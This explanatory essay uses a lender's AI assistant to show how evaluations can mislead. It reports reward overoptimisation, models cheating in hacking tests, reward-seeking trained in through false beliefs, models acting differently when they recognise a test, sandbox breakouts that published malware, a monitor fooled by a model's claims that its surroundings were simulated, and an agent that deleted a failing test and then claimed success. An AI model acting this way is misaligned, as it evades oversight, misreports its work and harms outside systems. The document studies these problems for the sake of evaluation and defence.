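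Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many there could have been before a published claim stopped being statistically significant. They examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the model ranked just below it. Only three passed an ordinary significance test, before any allowance for hidden versions. One of the three, about the model in third place, would fail if its developer had tried as few as three versions. For nearly all of these pairs, then, a lender would have little reason to pay more for the higher-ranked model. This isn't evidence of manipulation, because neighbours in a crowded table are bound to have similar scores.

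### Developers who train towards the test

Training can optimise a measure much harder than staff can by picking the best of 20 scores. Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against those scores.

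In one experiment, researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

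Let d be a measure of how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The gold score followed

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. On the first curve, the gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is gone at twice that distance. On the second, it peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it disappears. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, held up better.

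Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal effects. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true at ordinary lengths, and the language model might then write far too much. Regressional effects can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed noise they would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

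These were GPT-3 models, and the gold model was only a substitute for people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It also describes how performance can level off or fall once optimisation passes a certain point.

Training on data that resembles the test can raise a score in a similar way. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The trained model may have become better at pleasing Arena visitors, but that doesn't help a lender that needs payslips read correctly.

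### Models that exploit the scoring

Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model. Current models do try to get around tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hacking evaluations, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to break those rules in some runs. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

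One task was impossible because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI used another language model to monitor the records for cheating, and calls the rates it found lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. It tested the monitor on examples that people had already found, which are probably easier to spot than those nobody has noticed. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

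AISI found no clear link between models' capability and how often they tried to cheat, and takes this as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. The cheating rates include failed attempts. Staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as AISI knows, no model cheated successfully in those results.

Whether a stolen answer leads to a cautious error depends on the claim being tested. In a hacking test, it makes a model look more dangerous than the test has shown it to be, so the error is usually cautious. In the lender's test, it would make a model that reads poorly look accurate.

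Some models go further and adjust their behaviour to whatever they believe will score well. In training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what the developers want, so the two are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by giving models false beliefs.

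Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
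| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. On average, the trend also appeared in coding tests about style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the late model wasn't simply more suggestible. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

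The o3 versions had no safety training, so these rates don't describe the product that OpenAI released. The tests covered only coding, and the documents may have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the comparison between early and late versions is good evidence that this training made the model more responsive to its grader.

The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied tasks, including some where pursuing that goal leads to a low score. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model whose goal is to satisfy its graders. If such a model correctly predicts what each grader rewards, it scores well on every task, so training never penalises the goal.

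A good test score would then show the lender how the assistant behaves when it expects a reward for accuracy. It would be weaker evidence about approvals that nobody checks, especially if the model can tell when someone is testing it. The next section covers this problem, called evaluation awareness.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost to the lender | What it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- |
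| Held-out tests that change regularly | About 750 hours to check 3,000 new applications, and scores that are harder to compare between years | Regressional effects, if staff use the new test to choose a version; adversarial effects, if the same trick works on any test |
| Deciding in advance what to report | Staff can't easily adapt the test to a risk they discover later | Extremal, causal and adversarial effects |
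| Several unlike indicators | More data to collect, and results that may conflict | Adversarial effects, if someone can optimise all the indicators at once |
| Random audits | Checkers' time | Regressional effects in the original scores, and rare failures of any kind |
| No bonuses tied to safety indicators | Managers lose a way to reward safety work | Regressional and extremal effects, which need no motive |

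Fresh tests can help during training as well as afterwards. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. This reduces the extremal loss but not the regressional loss. They derived the result under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and limit private testing, perhaps to three versions at a time. A limit alone would reduce the effect of luck but not remove it. In the lender's example, the best of three equally good versions would still score about 91.3% on average.

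*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the measure after development, all of which involve trade-offs. A secret test is harder for an outside reviewer to criticise. Choosing the measure after development stops developers from aiming at it but lets staff pick a flattering one. The lender could prevent both by registering ten tests before development begins and having an outsider draw three at random once it ends.

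Random audits work well against common shortcuts. If a loan officer skips the documents in one review out of ten, an auditor who repeats 50 randomly chosen reviews has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of the skipped ones. If the officer skips one in 1,000, the chance is only about 5%.

Removing bonuses doesn't remove every incentive, because a team that wants to release its product on time still wants a good result. Keeping a safety test out of a model's training is the equivalent of removing bonuses. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the monitor's count may fall because the model has stopped cheating or because it has learned what the monitor misses.

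### Imperfect targets can still help

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even when a Goodhart effect weakens a measure, the outcome may still be better than it would have been without any optimisation. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score improved before it fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have gained from an imperfect proxy. But the proxy score kept rising past that point, so Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they also had the gold score.

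The lender could use a target in the same way. In the earlier example, loan officers caught 30% of the misread incomes that managers had planted. Managers might set a target of 60%, which officers reach partly by reading more carefully and partly by learning to recognise the trial applications. The lender then plants 200 errors of a kind the officers haven't seen, and they catch 45%. The official figure overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but officers now catch one and a half times as many errors as before. Managers should keep the target while results on unfamiliar errors continue to improve, and replace it if only the official figure is improving.

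## Why safety in tests can differ from safety in use

Even if the lender runs every test honestly, with no bonus tied to the result, the assistant could make more serious errors in use than in testing. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. A test that counts exactly the errors the lender cares about has good construct validity, but it can still have poor external validity if next year's documents, staff or attackers differ from those in the test.

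### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

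In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Part of the gap came from which scores the researchers counted. When they included scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. But by then doctors may already have noticed the illness, and a model can achieve a high AUC by detecting signs of their response.

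Epic replied that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the company revised the model, changed how it defined the onset of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records first. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

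The lender's archive could make test results misleading in the same way. When a payslip is unreadable, staff ask for a better copy, and the archive may keep only that one. The lender would then be testing the assistant on documents that the assistant won't have when a real application arrives. The lender should test the assistant on each file as the applicant first sent it.

### Benchmarks and real work

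In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch also gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. It reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

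On the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A benchmark question with one checkable answer gives a model little chance to make those mistakes, which may be why the index didn't separate the two.

The approach grew out of an essay in which a writer at Epoch AI picked tasks from their own job and tried to get the best AI agents to do them. The writer calls this kind of evaluation subjective. Another organisation's tasks and graders might produce a different gap, or none. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* instead uses commissioned projects, each with a client's brief, and counts how often judges rate the model's work at least as highly as the professional's. Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, met this standard on 15.8% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%.

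A lender choosing between two models can test both on the same sample of its own applications. A small sample can be enough to detect a large difference. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks for each model, a gap between pass rates of 65% and 82% would be almost three times its standard error.

### People in the loop

The lender's tests measure the assistant's recommendations, but applicants get the decisions made after loan officers review them. Suppose the assistant recommends 10,000 declines, of which 400 are wrong. Officers catch 30% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier trial, but also overturn 2% of the 9,600 correct ones. Wrong declines fall from 400 to 280, but the officers add 192 wrong approvals, so total errors rise to 472.

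Reviewers are more likely to help when they are better than the AI at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

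Reviewers can also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

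A trial with too many planted errors will overstate the share of errors that officers catch in ordinary work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the lender slips its 200 trial applications into a single week's queue, officers will meet errors far more often than usual, so it should spread them over a year.

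The lender can find out what the officers add by comparing the error rates of the assistant alone, officers who can't see its recommendation, and officers who can, all on the same set of applications with known answers.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort test results in two ways, as O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may act safer and more cooperative than it is.

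In December 2026 OpenAI said its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. In a separate post, OpenAI says awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

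Most tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most tests were identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

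A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a possible alignment test in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming, but in no cases in tests of ability.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better, either. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that mistakenly treats a test as a measure of persistence might continue past a warning that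 it would obey in ordinary work.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat. The line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hinted at what the test was for, so this result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

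### Two readings of a low violation rate

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Its outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models.

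On the favourable reading, Anthropic has trained Mythos 5.2 to respect limits, and it will also respect them in use. Opus 5.5 gives this reading some support because its violation rate was almost the same, though it showed less suspicion of being tested. On the unfavourable reading, Mythos 5.2 respects limits when it suspects a test and would break them more often in use.

The worst case for the unfavourable reading is that suspicion prevents every violation. All the observed violations would then come from the scenarios in which the model suspected nothing. If it suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, its violation rate in the others is

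3.1% ÷ (1 − s)

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Violation rate without suspicion, in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a blogger writing as cheema, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

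If the 43% figure roughly applies to the sandbox test, even the worst case is far below Mythos 5's 39%, and most of the improvement is real. If the 96% figure applies, the low rate rules out almost nothing. The lower figure seems the better guide to behaviour, because considering a possibility is much weaker than acting on it, but neither figure comes from the sandbox test.

As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Comparing violation rates with and without that suspicion would be a start, though the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones that most tempt the model to break the rules. A better experiment would run the same scenarios with signs of a test added and removed.

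The lender can at least avoid giving its assistant obvious signs that it is being tested. It could put test documents in the normal queue, with ordinary file names and dates, and then have a separate model try to pick them out. If that model does little better than chance, the assistant probably has few clues too.

### What a search can miss

A report of no incidents can mean that none happened or that nobody found them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started looking for similar events in its own hacking tests.

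Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this first search, which found the three break-ins mentioned earlier, involving six of 141,006 runs. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

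The first search was also incomplete because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while collecting material for METR's outside review, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

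How reassuring that is depends on the chance that the search would have found another incident if there was one:

share of relevant records searched × chance that the first stage flags the incident × chance that the second stage recognises it

If the three factors were, hypothetically, 95%, 90% and 80%, the search would find an incident 68% of the time. Adding more transcripts can raise only the first factor.

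The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it broadened the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside partner. An incident that left no public address in the transcript might not have reached the second stage.

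The reviewing model can also be misled. When Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors on the incident with the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When staff removed the written reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

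Two searches that work independently can be used to estimate what both missed. Suppose one of the lender's teams looks for planted text with software and finds 12 cases, while another reads the same documents by eye and finds 10, six of which are also on the first list. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, which suggests a total of

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

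Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because well-hidden text is likely to escape both teams.

### Rare situations

Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated that its models would behave this badly. If the six runs were scattered at random among the 141,006, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including at least one. Anthropic had also never tested its models on a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

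Once it knew what to look for, it built a simulation of that situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are compatible with harm being very rare in use, since

rate in use = how often the situation arises × rate of harm in that situation

If the situation arose in one run in 10,000, a rate of 82% would mean harm in about one run in 12,000. Anthropic doesn't know how often it arises. The 82% may also be higher than the rate in real use, because an automated auditor in the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

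In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake. Suspecting a test may therefore have made these models behave worse. If the same is true of Mythos 5.2, its 3.1% violation rate could overestimate the rate in real use.

### Forecasting the rate in use

Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with what happened.

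The researchers looked at about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method usually predicted whether it rose or fell. In the 13 cases where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 12 times and the prompts seven times. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

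The forecasts of actual rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment didn't match the real one, and engineers can make the simulation more realistic. When Williams and colleagues gave a simulator of coding tools access to the original conversation, the code and other records, another model could no longer distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

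A simulation can miss rare failures even if its conversations are realistic. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Some behaviour can be measured directly in use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of agents overselling their success in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the nonprofit Transluce's own work, so other users' rates may differ.

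### Releasing in stages

The lender can collect field evidence before it depends on the assistant. For two weeks, the assistant could read all 4,000 incoming applications while staff make every decision without seeing its output. This tests it on current documents at no risk to applicants. Next, the lender could use the assistant's recommendations for 5% of applications, about 100 a week, and check all of them. If the assistant made serious errors in 1% of applications, this stage would produce about one a week, compared with 20 after a full release.

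The 5% stage covers things that the silent trial can't, such as how officers respond to the recommendations. But at 100 applications a week, the lender needs 30 weeks to collect the 3,000 clean applications that would support its claim. Attackers may also ignore a system that handles so few loans.

Suppose the assistant made no serious errors in the original test of 4,000 but five in the 4,000 silent readings. If the true rates were equal, all five errors would fall in the second group only 1 time in 32, so the assistant is probably doing worse on current documents. Two errors would be weak evidence, because both would fall in the second group a quarter of the time by chance. The comparison is fair only if the same checkers use the same definition of a serious error both times.

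The lender should keep these comparisons for every version. If the last few versions each made serious errors up to three times as often in use as in testing, a test result just under 1 in 1,000 isn't good enough for the next one. The lender could instead require a bound of 1 in 3,000, which would take about 9,000 test applications without a serious error.

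## How to review someone else's case

Suppose the lender's board asks an outside reviewer whether to believe the case. It runs to 200 pages, and the reviewer has two weeks. Reading it from front to back would mean spending most of that time on the longest sections, whether or not they matter most, so the reviewer needs to decide what order to check it in.

### Claims before results

The reviewer examines the top claim and its context before the results. The lender's case covers only personal loans. If the head of lending says small businesses will also apply from the first day, the case doesn't cover part of what the board is about to approve, however good the test results are.

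Next, the reviewer supposes that each claim in turn is false and works out how that would affect the top claim. This shows which claims the top claim depends on most.

| Claim in the lender's case | If it is false | Support in the case | Time to spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year's documents will resemble the archive | The results on reading errors and fairness may not apply | One sentence, marked as an assumption | 3 days |
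| The assistant made no serious error in the test | The lender has not shown that it meets its limit | A test report | 3 days |
| Attackers will do no better than the lender's testers | Planted text may change more decisions than the lender tolerates | A description of the testers | 2 days |
| Staff keep records for six months | The lender breaks a rule, but the assistant reads no worse | The log settings | 1 hour |

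The claim about the archive deserves a lot of time because two sets of results depend on it and the case includes barely any argument for it. Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities plays a similar role in its argument about misalignment.

### From the number back to the records

The reviewer then traces the important numbers from the case to the test report, to the raw records, and finally to how staff chose those records. The case reports no serious errors in 4,000 applications, but the records show that staff drew 4,300 and dropped 300 that the checkers found hard to read. The case also reports 600 failed attacks with planted text, but testers made 250 of those attempts before the lender replaced its filter.

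Neither discovery refutes a claim, so the reviewer writes each one down as a defeater, with a way to settle it. Settling "The dropped applications contain serious errors" means rereading 300 applications, and settling "The new filter is weaker than the old one" means running more attacks on the new filter.

Writing these defeaters before reading the authors' list helps the reviewer avoid being steered towards doubts the authors can already answer. The reviewer can then compare the two lists to estimate roughly how many doubts both sides missed, using the method applied earlier to two searches for planted text. If the authors list 15 defeaters, the reviewer lists 12 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30. Together they have found 21, so about nine are missing, and probably more, since both sides tend to overlook the same obscure defeaters.

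Suppose a senior loan officer rereads the 300 dropped applications and finds two serious errors. The reviewer can now recompute the 95% upper bounds.

| Event | In the case | In the records | Recomputed bound | Lender's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious reading error | None in 4,000 (bound 0.075%) | Two in 4,300 | 0.146% | 0.1% |
| Planted text changes a decision | None in 600 attempts (bound 0.498%) | None in 350 attempts on the current filter | 0.85% | 0.5% |

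Two errors in 4,300 is a rate of 0.047%, less than half the limit, so the assistant may well be good enough, but the lender hasn't shown that it is.

### What nobody measured

The reviewer should ask for a list of every test the team has run, including those left out of the case. If the team ran 14 tests and the case describes nine, the other five may have been early trials or bad results. The reviewer can also compare the tests with lists the development team doesn't control, such as the channels in the lender's accounts and the subjects of customers' complaints. Loan officers may know of problems that no test covers.

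METR (2026) looked for gaps of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It summarised Anthropic's argument, assessed whether the information was adequate and the reasoning rigorous, set out its disagreements and recommended ways to reduce the risk. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It also thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

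METR reviewed the 11 February version and the 3 March revision, published both reviews, and recommended the review of the original. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict on the corrected version, readers can't see how much needed correcting.

### What would change the verdict

A claim can be supported, unsupported or false, and the reviewer should say which, and what evidence would change that. For the lender, the verdict might read:

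- **Reading errors:** unsupported. A fresh sample of 6,300 applications with no more than two serious errors would support the claim.
- **Planted text:** unsupported. Another 250 attempts on the current filter without a success would support the claim, if the testers are as capable as real attackers.

A favourable verdict needs the same scrutiny. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence does not help anyone decide whether to release the next model, which the public will not have used yet.

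### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished in March 2005, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official 2009 review, quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* (Aerossurance) reproduces his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

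The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, the contractor that drew it up, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". A reviewer could have found this by counting entries in the hazard list.

By the zero-failure formula, at 95% confidence, 30 years without a particular kind of accident also rules out only rates above about one every ten years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes the review's point that, judged only on past incidents, the Challenger space shuttle and the Piper Alpha platform could both have passed as safe the day before their disasters.

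In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of military safety cases of that period. They included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, neglect of ageing, and audits that checked only the process. A reviewer can look for most of these without expertise in aircraft.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method encourages this kind of failure. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. If they were asked instead to show how the system could cause an accident, they would look in different places. Sujan and colleagues also cite her on the lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

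The bias can make a case worthless as evidence. If a team would have concluded "safe" whatever it found, that conclusion is as likely for a dangerous aircraft as for a safe one. A reviewer can check for this by asking what the team changed because of the case. If years of analysis led to no repair, restriction or redesign, either the system had no faults or the team didn't seriously look for them.

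Defenders have answers to both complaints. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "Risk Cases". Assurance 2.0 includes a search for defeaters. This only partly answers Leveson, because authors can choose defeaters they know how to dismiss. The search works better if an outsider does it. On effectiveness, nobody has shown that regulation without safety cases works better either. *Safety Cases* (Habli, 2020) discusses what evidence could settle the matter.

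### METR's verdict on Anthropic's misalignment argument

In a review METR published on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

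A verdict based on a system's limited capabilities may not last long. Suppose a reviewer accepts the lender's weak monitoring because the assistant can't pay out money. Once the lender connects the assistant to its payment system, the case depends on that weak monitoring. Anthropic likewise can't apply METR's agreement to more capable models without better evidence about its safeguards or those models' alignment.

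The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, and says it did not change any conclusion.

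Even if a company doesn't veto a particular review, its power to do so matters to someone reading a series of them. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and blocks two of the critical ones. The public then sees eight reviews, of which 25% are critical instead of 40%. Anthropic let such a critical review appear, which is some evidence that it wasn't using its veto this way.

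In earlier reviews of sabotage risk, METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but objected to the reasoning. METR (2025) thought a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 might be overconfident about the model's inclinations and how reliable monitoring was. It accepted the conclusion partly because the model's capabilities were limited and because of experience with earlier models. In its March 2026 review, METR found several supporting claims weak. Each time, its agreement depended partly on considerations that will matter less as models improve.

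### How much a reviewer gets to see

| Access | What the reviewer can check | What may stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents only | Whether the reasoning holds and the numbers agree | Records that the authors left out |
| Documents and the model | Whether the model behaves as the case describes | How staff use and monitor the model |
| A place inside the company | Logs, permissions, internal drafts and the doubts of staff | Problems that have left no record and that no employee has noticed |

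Reviewers can learn a lot more by asking questions than by reading documents alone. For the March review, METR (2026) received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the 2025 pilot, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic might not have noticed them if METR had only read the finished report.

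Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. GovAI argues that risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which these tests can't examine. For example, Anthropic's classifiers blocked nothing on its contractors' platforms for 11 months. Someone testing the public service would have found the classifiers working, but someone inside the company could have found the problem by comparing a list of platforms with the classifiers' logs.

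GovAI recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear route for escalating concerns. The evaluators would first examine the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review before this announcement and didn't have that access.

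Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

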